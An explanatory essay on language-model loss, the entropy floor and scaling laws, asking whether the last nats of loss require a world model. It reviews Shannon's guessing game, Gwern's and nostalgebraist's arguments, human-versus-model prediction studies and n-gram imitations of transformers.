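# Do the last nats of language-model loss require a world model?

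## Loss, nats and the entropy floor

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Before training a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in conversation, developers run a neural network over trillions of words and adjust its parameters so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. The number they minimize is called the loss. It falls steeply at first, while the network picks up spelling, syntax and common word combinations, and then more and more slowly.

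Researchers disagree about how a network can remove the last, slow-to-fall part of the loss. Some argue that it must model the situations that texts describe, such as who is in the room, who is still alive and where the key is. Others reply that few words in ordinary text depend on such things, so surface regularities and memorized facts can take a network very close to the lowest possible loss. Both arguments rely on exactly defined quantities, but nobody can directly measure one of them, the lowest possible loss.

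### Scoring a prediction

Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, about four to five characters long in English. At each position the model takes the preceding tokens, the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the token that came next had probability $q$, the token-level loss at that position is $-\ln q$. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. The loss of a model on a text of $T$ tokens is the average:

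$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. Here is a short sentence with invented but plausible probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| lent | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Tom | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| her | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| umbrella | 0.02 | 3.91 |
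| and | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| got | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| wet | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The total loss is 32.2 nats, or 3.58 nats per token. The opening words have the highest loss because the model has little or no context for predicting them. Real documents show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) found that the average loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, drops sharply over the first words of news articles.

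The same numbers measure compression, since a lower loss means a shorter message. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 q$ bits to transmit a token to which the model assigns probability $q$. The sentence above takes 46.5 bits, or about six bytes, compared with 39 bytes as plain text.

Much of the older literature counts in bits per character. To convert, multiply by the number of characters per token and by 0.693:

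$$\text{nats per token} = \text{bits per character} \times \text{characters per token} \times 0.693$$

The middle factor depends on the model's vocabulary and on the text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted 4.79 characters per token for the small open model OLMo 2 1B on C4, a large collection of English web pages, but only 3.93 on a corpus of poetry. One bit per character is therefore 3.3 nats per token on those web pages and 2.7 on the poems. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At their figure of three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Losses per token from models with different vocabularies are not comparable until they are converted this way, so several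 of the figures below are per character or per byte, which are nearly the same in plain English text.

### The floor and the excess

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that in some context the next word is "he" half the time and "she" half the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. A predictor that gives each word probability 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats, and no predictor can do better. One that gives "he" 0.9 and "she" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The entropy floor for this context is 0.69 nats, and the second predictor's excess loss is the difference, 0.51 nats.

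In general, write $p$ for the true distribution of the next token in a context and $q$ for the model's distribution. Averaged over contexts,

$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]}_{\text{entropy floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens that could come next, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over the same tokens. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

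A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a 70 percent chance come next 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a calibrated model's excess loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but not reflected in the prediction. For example, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in English is perfectly calibrated but has an enormous excess. Real models seem to be close to calibrated. Corrections that the paper fitted to 45 public models lowered the loss by less than 0.34 percent, although the corrections may have missed some errors. So the excess of a trained model is mostly unused information from the context, and the dispute is over what it would take to use it.

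### Why the floor is only an estimate

Computing the floor requires the true distribution $p$, which can't be estimated by counting because a context of a few hundred tokens occurs only once, with one continuation. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) concludes that if a prefix is unique in the data, its empirical entropy is zero, because its observed continuation has a frequency of 100 percent. This is true of a finite archive, but it doesn't imply that the writer had no choice, and a lookup table that reached zero loss on the archive would be useless on a new text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model of it. The floor is an idealization, but the whole argument depends on it.

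We can measure an upper bound on the entropy floor, because any predictor's loss is at least as high as the floor. Each better predictor lowers this bound.

The earliest good predictors of English text were people. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon described a game in which a subject sees a passage up to some point and guesses the next symbol, one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess is right. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly the first time and needed more than five guesses on only eight. In a similar run, errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the thought could continue in more ways.

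The numbers of guesses contain the whole text in another form. An identical twin of the subject, making the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from them. So the entropy of the text per letter cannot exceed the entropy of the guess counts, and that gives an upper bound. The lower bound comes from asking how predictable a language could be and still produce those counts. The extreme case is one in which every context allows some number of next letters, all equally likely. If $q_i$ is the fraction of letters that the subject found on guess $i$, the bounds are

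$$\sum_{i} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The gap between them exists because the game records only the order in which a person ranks the letters, not how much more likely the person thinks one letter is than another. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this point in separating guessing from language modeling. With 100 letters of context, Shannon got 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, or 2.0 to 4.3 nats per token at 4.79 characters per token. The lower figure is less certain because its proof assumes an ideal guesser, and Shannon had only rough calculations to suggest that the slack in the bound makes up for human mistakes.

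Later estimates were mostly near the top of that range or above it. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from Cover and King, who had people bet on the next letter, 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from string matching. Volunteers have since played the guessing game in other languages. Those in *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) started with 70 characters of context so that they would not give up early.

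Language models now give much tighter upper bounds on the entropy of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored public models on web pages from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte, which is below Shannon's lower bound. The two results are consistent because the model had up to about a thousand tokens of context, while Shannon's subject had 100 letters of a single book. Scheibner and colleagues found that the models they tested fell within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context, and that on most kinds of text the loss keeps falling as the context grows.

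Estimates of the floor also depend on genre, so each holds only for the kind of text it was based on. With OLMo 2 1B, Scheibner and colleagues found a significantly higher loss per character on poems than on C4 or English Wikipedia, and the loss seemed to level off with longer context only on the poems. They could not tell whether this comes from the poems themselves or from how much the model's training data resembled them. Loss can differ even between two samples of web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss for GLM-4.5-Base of 0.417 nats per byte on C4 and 0.353 on the pages from August 2026.

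### Scaling laws and the last nats

The other route to the floor is to watch how loss falls as models grow, and to extrapolate. Over many orders of magnitude the curve follows a simple form:

$$L = E + k\,C^{-a}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation spent on training, $k$ and $a$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. The second term is the excess. A common version splits it into one part that shrinks with the number of parameters $N$ and another that shrinks with the number of training tokens $D$. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted this version to the data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study by DeepMind, and got

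$$L = 1.817 + \frac{477.82}{N^{0.3473}} + \frac{2143.62}{D^{0.3672}}$$

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives these values in nats per token:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Excess over $E$ | Excess as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.95 | 0.14 | 7% |

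Each row uses about a hundred times as much computation as the one above. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 8 percent, but the excess falls by more than half. The fit implies that halving the excess takes about fifty times as much computation at any scale. Leaving $E$ out of the formula hides this steady rate. When Barkeshli and colleagues left it out in fitting the loss of the Pythia models, an open family of different sizes, the exponent was nearly half what it was with $E$ included.

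"The last nats" therefore means the last part of the excess, not of the total loss. No model will reduce the 1.95 nats in the bottom row to zero. If the fit is right, 1.82 of them come from the writer's free choices, such as naming the woman Ruth or having a character lend an umbrella instead of a coat. A better understanding of the world would not reduce that part.

The fitted $E$ is the loss that one family of models would approach if the chosen formula held forever, which need not be the entropy floor. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows the Chinchilla study in treating $E$ as the entropy floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law of this shape in which the constant is exactly the loss of an ideal predictor, but that constant comes from theory, not from a fit. Barkeshli and colleagues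 fitted a value of 2.80 nats per token to tiny two-layer networks that saw only 100 tokens of context, and this clearly reflects the networks more than English. The fitted value also depends on the formula. For models of computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* reports a substantial floor from the Chinchilla formula and a floor near zero from a rival called Farseer.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the best current estimate of the entropy floor for recent web text. Using 28 sets of models in five families, they put it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They cut the range off at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss. At 4.7 bytes per token, this model's loss exceeds the floor by about 0.08 nats per token on the central estimate and 0.35 at the bottom of the range, which is between 5 and 22 percent of its loss. At the top of the range the excess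 is zero by construction. Over a text of a thousand tokens, an excess of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 80 nats.

### Latent state, world models and shortcuts

Latent state consists of facts about the described situation that the text does not restate but that determine what can come next. For example, after "Ruth lent Tom her umbrella", Ruth no longer has the umbrella, which constrains what can happen when it rains. Scheibner and colleagues discuss a different hidden quantity, a variable common to a whole text that the model estimates more precisely as it processes more of the text, much as a reader works out the topic. Inferring such a variable can lower the loss a great deal even if the model does not track who has what.

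A world model is an internal representation of latent state, with rules for updating it, that a language model uses for prediction. In this scene, a network with a world model would represent something equivalent to "Tom has the umbrella", update that if Tom gave the umbrella back ten sentences later, and use it to predict who was dry. Information about who had the umbrella would not count if researchers could find it in the network but it had no effect on predictions.

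A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on typical text without representing the latent state, for example "after *umbrella* and *got*, expect *wet*." This rule does well on the sentence in the table, but it would also favor *wet* if Ruth had borrowed the umbrella instead of lending it.

Suppose the text "Ruth lent Tom her umbrella. Only one of them got wet:" continues with the token "Ruth". An n-gram model, which predicts from how often each continuation followed the last few tokens, has no way to choose the name. A rule that repeats the latest name wrongly predicts "Tom". Here "Ruth" is a reasoning-dependent token, one that a model can predict well only by inferring latent state, not from local patterns or recall.

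Whether a token counts as reasoning-dependent depends on how well a shortcut must predict it. A shortcut that splits its probability evenly between the two names loses 0.69 nats here, less than the model in the table lost on "wet". By a lenient standard the token needs no reasoning, but by a strict one it does. The label also depends on which shortcuts are available to the model. If the passage is famous, recall is enough, and if the story adds that Ruth came home dripping, a crude association between the name and the water will do. "Ruth" is therefore reasoning-dependent only in a given context and relative to the shortcuts that an analyst has thought of. The unit of counting matters too. A long name may take up several tokens, of which only the first is hard to predict, so Verma and colleagues score a word by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. An analyst who counts tokens in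 such a text will find a smaller share that needs reasoning than one who counts words. Any estimate of how common reasoning-dependent tokens are depends on these choices.

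## The claim that the last bits demand the most understanding

### A gap of 0.2 bits per character

The claim that the last part of the loss demands the most understanding began as a question. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert et al., 2011) compared Cover and King's 1.25 bits per character for people betting on the next letter with the 1.46 of a program that counted sequences of characters. People use everything they know about the language and the world when they bet, so Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn the grammar of English and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character between the two results. At 4.79 characters per token, that is about 0.66 nats per token.

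They doubted that it would work, because only a very large model could learn such things and measuring its loss precisely enough might take impractical amounts of text. They also thought the loss was the wrong objective, because its value depends mostly on the most frequent phrases, while rare but grammatical phrases matter just as much for learning syntax. They used a ranking rule instead. Their network scored every window of 11 words in Wikipedia, and training pushed the score of each real window at least one point above that of the same window with its middle word replaced. The margin was the same for common and rare phrases. The resulting word representations placed "France" near "Austria" and "Belgium". Using these representations as the starting point for a system that labels who did what to whom in a sentence raised its score from 71.0 to 74.2 out of 100.

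### Gwern's ladder

The question returned as a thesis in Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by a pseudonymous writer about OpenAI's GPT-3, which had just shown how much a network could gain from size. Gwern quotes the question, without the doubts that follow it, under the words "The last bits are deepest." The argument follows a model that learns to predict text one character at a time:

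| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Frequencies of letters and spaces | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur near each other | just under 3 |
| Sentences that mean something, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences sound human | 1 to 2 |

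Gwern took these figures from watching small networks train and offers them only as illustration.

In the lower rows, errors become rare, and the words a model needs to avoid them are further back in the text. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has one extra bit of loss at the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so its average loss rises by 0.014 bits per character, which agrees with Gwern's figure of under 0.02. Continuity errors add far less. Gwern estimates that calling a character alive and then treating the same character as dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

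Gwern estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. To close that gap, Gwern argues, a model has to know that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, keep track of who is dead, see where an essay is heading, and follow a dozen schemers at a dinner party. For ideal prediction, "nothing less than true understanding will suffice." Gwern also argues that once a model has learned everything easy, only the hard things are left to learn. Scheibner and colleagues' results with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fit this second claim. Its loss with short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while its loss with thousands of characters of context improved much more slowly.

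Gwern is less confident than the essay's slogan suggests. Gwern calls the argument logically impeccable but found it unconvincing before GPT-3, because many algorithms solve every problem in theory and none in practice. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists, or a network might spend all its capacity on facts and surface patterns.

### Why memorizing should stop paying

A network might also lower its loss by storing text instead of understanding it. Gwern agrees that networks do this first, since memorized pieces and surface features are quickest to learn. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space a general addition procedure would take, enough to cover all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. With enough varied examples, a table of stored sums takes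 up more of the network than the procedure would and still misses most sums, so training comes to favor the procedure.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* applies the idea to both brains and machines. In its example, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The post also describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This prediction depends on how many characters the line already contains, which the text never states. The researchers found that Claude represents this count as a position on a helix-shaped curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares counts by rotating such curves. So training on prediction can produce a mechanism that tracks a quantity not given in the text.

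Line breaks come many times a page, though, while a character's death matters much less often. Gwern allows that a model may see too few examples of rare problems to do better than memorize, and that generalization helps most on problems that are similar but not too similar. Stories also differ from sums because an approximate answer earns credit. A model can use a memorized story to make a fairly good guess about a similar one, whereas a memorized sum doesn't help with a different sum.

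### How little the average moves

Suppose that one token in 10,000 turns on whether a character is alive, and that a model which used to give the right word a probability of 0.5 now gives it 0.99. The average loss falls by

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.00007 \text{ nats per token}$$

That is about 0.00002 bits per character, well within Gwern's ten-thousandth. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated an excess of about 0.08 nats per token for the best public model, which is more than a thousand times as large. A developer looking only at the average loss would not notice whether the model had learned to keep track of deaths.

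A training set of 2 trillion tokens would still contain 200 million of these tokens, and a wrong prediction on one of them corrects the network as strongly as an equally wrong prediction on any other token. But the network has limited capacity, and learning many other patterns would lower the loss more for the same number of parameters.

A shortcut can also get much of the gain. If a rule of thumb, such as "people mentioned in the last paragraph are usually alive", picks the right word nine times in ten and gives its choice a probability of 0.9, its average loss on these tokens is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.01 for the model that tracks the deaths. The rule gets just over half of the gain, and tracking the deaths would lower the average loss over all tokens by only another 0.00003 nats.

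### Four premises and a sliver

The fullest reply to Gwern came from nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The author, who ran a Tumblr bot on successive GPT models and had read tens of thousands of their outputs, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data, without new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the entropy floor.
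3. A model that captured every pattern in human text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It would have to write advanced mathematics textbooks, imitate each economist at a round table and translate between any two languages that any linguist can.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three and doubts the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much computation, the scaling curves are informative about the next few years. If it takes 100 factors of ten, they are not. The abilities that people mean by general intelligence might sit in the "very last tiny sliver of loss just above the intrinsic entropy of text", a difference so small that ordinary test sets could not detect it.

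Suppose the difference in loss between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an invented but plausible figure. The test set would then need about 200 million independent tokens for the 0.00007-nat gap in the dead character example to be two standard errors from zero. *quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also distinguishes perfect prediction from what scaling may achieve. A perfect predictor would have to model the writer's thoughts, which is far beyond human ability, but it is unclear whether scaling current methods gets anywhere near that.

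Gwern supported the fourth premise by arguing that GPT-3 had gained so much over GPT-2 by halving its loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure is in bits per token and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

Nostalgebraist thought the weak point was the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter at all. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting worked examples in the prompt, and on most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had helped little. Results from prompting also depend on whether the model can infer which task the user wants. The pseudonymous researcher janus had found that when GPT-3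 failed to translate French without examples, it often had not produced a translation at all, so examples seemed to help mostly by making the request clear.

The post also explains why progress would look gradual. The loss $-\ln q$ is steepest where $q$ is small. Raising a probability from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it by only 0.05. Training therefore mostly improves whatever a model does worst, and the model becomes passable at everything before it becomes reliable at anything. nostalgebraist's example is a plot summary that GPT-3 wrote for a Harry Potter film. In the summary, Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. On this view, larger models go longer before making such an error, but the error is just as senseless.

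### Compressed memorization

In the comments below the post, janus defended the enthusiasts, arguing that language models learn in a different order from people. They pick up the style of famous authors before they learn object permanence, but janus argued that this does not mean they never learn the deeper patterns. GPT-2 had trouble with object permanence, and GPT-3 had much less. In reply to the charge that this was only surface imitation, janus asked what the "real" patterns were supposed to be.

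nostalgebraist's answer was that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, first learns how text is regular, including syntax, and then uses those regularities to store huge amounts of training text in compressed form. To predict the next word, it averages over the many stored texts that resemble the current one. Superficial resemblances cancel out and deeper ones add up, so the average can look like reasoning. Understanding is not necessary for compression. A person who cannot summarize a difficult treatise on algebraic geometry can still shrink the file with an ordinary compression program.

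Nostalgebraist and janus disagreed about how to interpret one of janus's results. GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent when the prompt looked like Python documentation. In janus's view, GPT-3 had clearly learned to sort but sometimes failed to use what it had learned. Nostalgebraist thought it had no sorting procedure, only compressed memories of programming tutorials, plus some simple operations such as comparing small numbers. Nostalgebraist proposed reliability as the test of a real abstraction. On this view, English syntax passes because it works in every context, while an ability that depends on the wording of the prompt probably comes from averaging memories.

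This answers Gwern's argument about lookup tables. That argument compares a general procedure with a list of separate entries, but a compressed store grows much more slowly than a list and gives approximate answers to cases it has never seen. Memorizing would then remain worthwhile for much longer. nostalgebraist still expects that at large enough scale, models "will have to do the right thing or they'll stop progressing." Until then, there is so much left to memorize that the weakness could stay hidden for a long time while the imitation of abstract thought keeps improving. The two writers agree about the limit but differ over how far the loss can fall before a network has to change its method. The reliability test is also imperfect, since people who can do a sum sometimes fail it when the wording changes.

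### Forecasts that later models overtook

Some of the post's forecasts have failed. nostalgebraist expected that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, and they complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But besides lowering the loss on ordinary text, their developers trained these models to reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist had described human reasoning as a game between a "babbler" that produces text and a "critic" that rejects most of it, and doubted that a transformer would develop both inside itself. Training a model to write drafts, check them and discard them adds something like the critic. The failed forecasts are therefore strong evidence against a ceiling on what language models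 can do, but weaker evidence that the models gained these abilities by reducing the last part of the loss.

The claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly already needed correction when the post was published. In an addendum, nostalgebraist mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which performance on two tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The post also predicts that GPT-4 would still write text in which Dumbledore is killed and revived, only less often, and a single bad sample is enough to make that prediction true.

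### People as the benchmark

Gwern used human performance as the threshold, arguing that no one could reasonably deny that a model understood text if it predicted it as well as a person does, at under 0.7 bits per character. The best model in the tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues has reached 0.48 bits per byte on web pages. So the threshold matters only if people do score about 0.7 and a model can match them only by knowing what they know.

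Gwern found no human figures for GPT-3's main test sets. One of the few available, for a different set of sentences, was a perplexity (the exponential of the loss in nats) of 12. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced this number to a study in which people rated how human sentences seemed. The study's researchers fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of much weaker models and extended it far beyond the data. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the figure and ran two experiments on web text.

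In one experiment, 60 people guessed a passage one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and were still right between 26 and 32 percent of the time.

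The second experiment estimated the loss of human predictors. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If $h(x)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the token that really came next, then because the probabilities sum to one,

$$\frac{1}{h(y)} = \sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants the real token next to one that GPT-2 small had generated, asked how likely each was, and used the ratios to estimate human loss. It was higher than the loss of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game because it covers only 120 tokens, assumes that all the participants share one set of probabilities, and lets them choose among only 11 levels of confidence. People who are bad at stating odds would also score badly even if their expectations were good.

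The comparison may be unfair to people for several reasons. People do not know where a model's vocabulary splits words into pieces. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the 62 percent of tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably, but this also removed many rare names, so it is unclear whether the vocabulary was the cause. Five hours is also very little practice compared with the years that human champions spend on chess or go. And a player's deliberate guess may be worse than the expectations that the brain forms in ordinary reading.

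Reading times help with the last objection because they do not depend on deliberate guesses. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with reading speed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched readers better. Since then the relation has reversed, because words are more predictable to the newer models than to readers. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory. A model such as Llama 3 trains on as many as 15 trillion words, compared with at most 100 million that a child meets by age 12, so it can recall that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also copy a name exactly from thousands of words earlier. They describe the evidence for this explanation as preliminary, since most of it comes from correlations in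 ordinary reading data.

The guessing game in *Entropy of Ukrainian* shows how imprecise the human figures are. The volunteers' upper bound was 1.83 bits per character, or 1.20 after the researchers dropped the worst 65 percent of sessions. The best language model scored 0.72 on the same news sentences, all published after the tested models' training data ended. But the human lower bound was 0.60, so the model's score falls within the human range.

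Even if models predict text better than people do, the reason may not be understanding. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, GPT-2 writes less coherent text than people do, yet it can predict text better. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including rare names and quirks of format, which contribute heavily to the average loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a name like Tupelo, and that memory raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss falls by 0.004 nats per token, nearly 60 times the gain from keeping track of who is alive. A model's loss could therefore fall below Gwern's 0.7 bits because it predicts names and repeated phrases well, even if it still treats Dumbledore as alive after his death.

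## How much of the loss short context and word statistics remove

Predicting names and repeated phrases depends more on memory than on inference. To estimate how much of the loss requires anything besides memory, researchers give a predictor increasing amounts of context, from none to the last word or two, then a few hundred tokens, and finally a whole book. The drop in loss that occurs only with the longest contexts is an upper limit on what a model gains from tracking facts stated much earlier in the text.

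### From a uniform guess to a large model

A predictor that has no information beyond its vocabulary gives every token the same probability. With the 32,678-token vocabulary that Nguyen used in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), its loss is ln 32,678, or 10.39 nats, on every token.

Knowing how common each token is helps a great deal, because a few tokens make up much of any text. Under Zipf's law, a rough regularity of all languages, the *k*-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. If 32,678 tokens followed the law exactly, a predictor that always gave each token its overall frequency would have a loss of

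$$\ln Z + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{32{,}678}\frac{\ln k}{k} \approx 7.3 \text{ nats}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{32{,}678}\frac{1}{k} \approx 10.97$$

Knowing the previous token lowers the loss by almost as much again. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the overall token frequencies with the frequencies after each particular token and found an average divergence of 3.86 bits, or 2.68 nats. Subtracting this from 7.3 gives 4.6 nats, which is optimistic, because a token that occurs only three times in the training text appears to have at most three possible successors. Predictors of this kind do worse on new text. In *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), a bigram model, which looks only at the previous word, had a perplexity of about 310 (5.7 nats per word) with a standard correction for rare pairs and about 700 (6.6 nats)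 with a cruder one. Using longer sequences lowers the loss further. The character-counting program in Collobert and colleagues' comparison reached 1.46 bits per character, or about 4.8 nats per token.

Even small transformers do much better than this. Nguyen trained three on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On held-out articles, their losses were 2.63 nats with 160 million parameters, 2.43 with 420 million and 2.26 with 1.4 billion. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on recent web pages, which converts to 1.57 nats per token.

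| Predictor | Text | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over 32,678 tokens | any | 10.39 |
| Token frequencies | idealized, from Zipf's law | 7.3 |
| Previous word | lowercased text without punctuation | 5.7 (per word) |
| Counts of character sequences | English | 4.8 |
| Transformer, 160 million parameters | Wikipedia | 2.63 |
| Transformer, 1.4 billion parameters | Wikipedia | 2.26 |
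| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | web pages, August 2026 | 1.57 |

Token frequencies remove about 35 percent of the 8.8 nats between the top and bottom of the table, and counting short sequences brings the total to 63 percent. Nguyen's smallest transformer brings it to 88 percent. The remaining 12 percent, about one nat, is the gap between that transformer, which a university group could train, and one of the best models in the world.

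These shares are rough because the rows come from different texts and vocabularies. Reported losses for networks about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, differ by up to 0.44 nats, more than the 0.37 between Nguyen's smallest and largest Wikipedia models. *YuriiFormer* (2026) gives GPT-2's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as 3.12. A network of similar size trained on OpenWebText reached 2.92, and one with twenty times as much training reached 2.85. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) cites 3.29 for a copy of GPT-2 trained on FineWeb, another web collection.

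A network's loss falls through much the same stages as it trains. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the 160-million-parameter Pythia model starts with a loss of 11.0 nats, about the level of a uniform guess. Its loss falls to 8.2 after 128 training steps, 5.4 after 1,000 and 4.7 after 2,000. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* found that such networks' predictions first approach the overall token frequencies, then how often each token follows the previous one.

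### Rules that imitate a transformer

The table does not show whether a transformer beats the counting programs by using more context or by using the same few words better. Counts quickly become unreliable as sequences get longer, since most seven-word sequences in a new text never occurred in the text used for counting. A network can handle an unfamiliar sequence by ignoring the words that don't matter.

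Nguyen built a set of counting rules with the same freedom. Each rule looks at up to seven of the latest tokens, and for each one it either keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any token can match. The rule then searches the training text for the resulting pattern and predicts from what came next:

$$R(t) = \frac{\text{occurrences of the pattern followed by } t}{\text{occurrences of the pattern}}$$

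With seven tokens there are 378 rules. One of Nguyen's test stories, about a rhinoceros named Roxy, includes "Roxy loved to climb. She climbed trees". To predict the word after "She", the best rule keeps "loved", "climb" and "She" and replaces "to" and the period with wildcards. This pattern occurs 114 times in the training stories, most often followed by "climbed", which is correct. The transformer's top prediction was "would".

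For each prediction by a transformer, Nguyen found the rule with the closest probabilities and checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability. Nguyen did this on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and separately on Wikipedia.

| Tokens of context the rules may use | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 24.3% |
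| 3 | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 60.3% |
| 7 | 78.9% | 67.7% |

This does not show that little is left for deeper processing, because the procedure chooses each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. Nguyen points out that with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting that word with certainty, agreement would be 100 percent and would mean nothing. A counting program that must select its rule without seeing the transformer's prediction does much worse. The usual method, which uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training text, agreed with the transformer on 56.7 percent of tokens in TinyStories and 43.9 percent in Wikipedia. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. They do not explain how the network selects among them.

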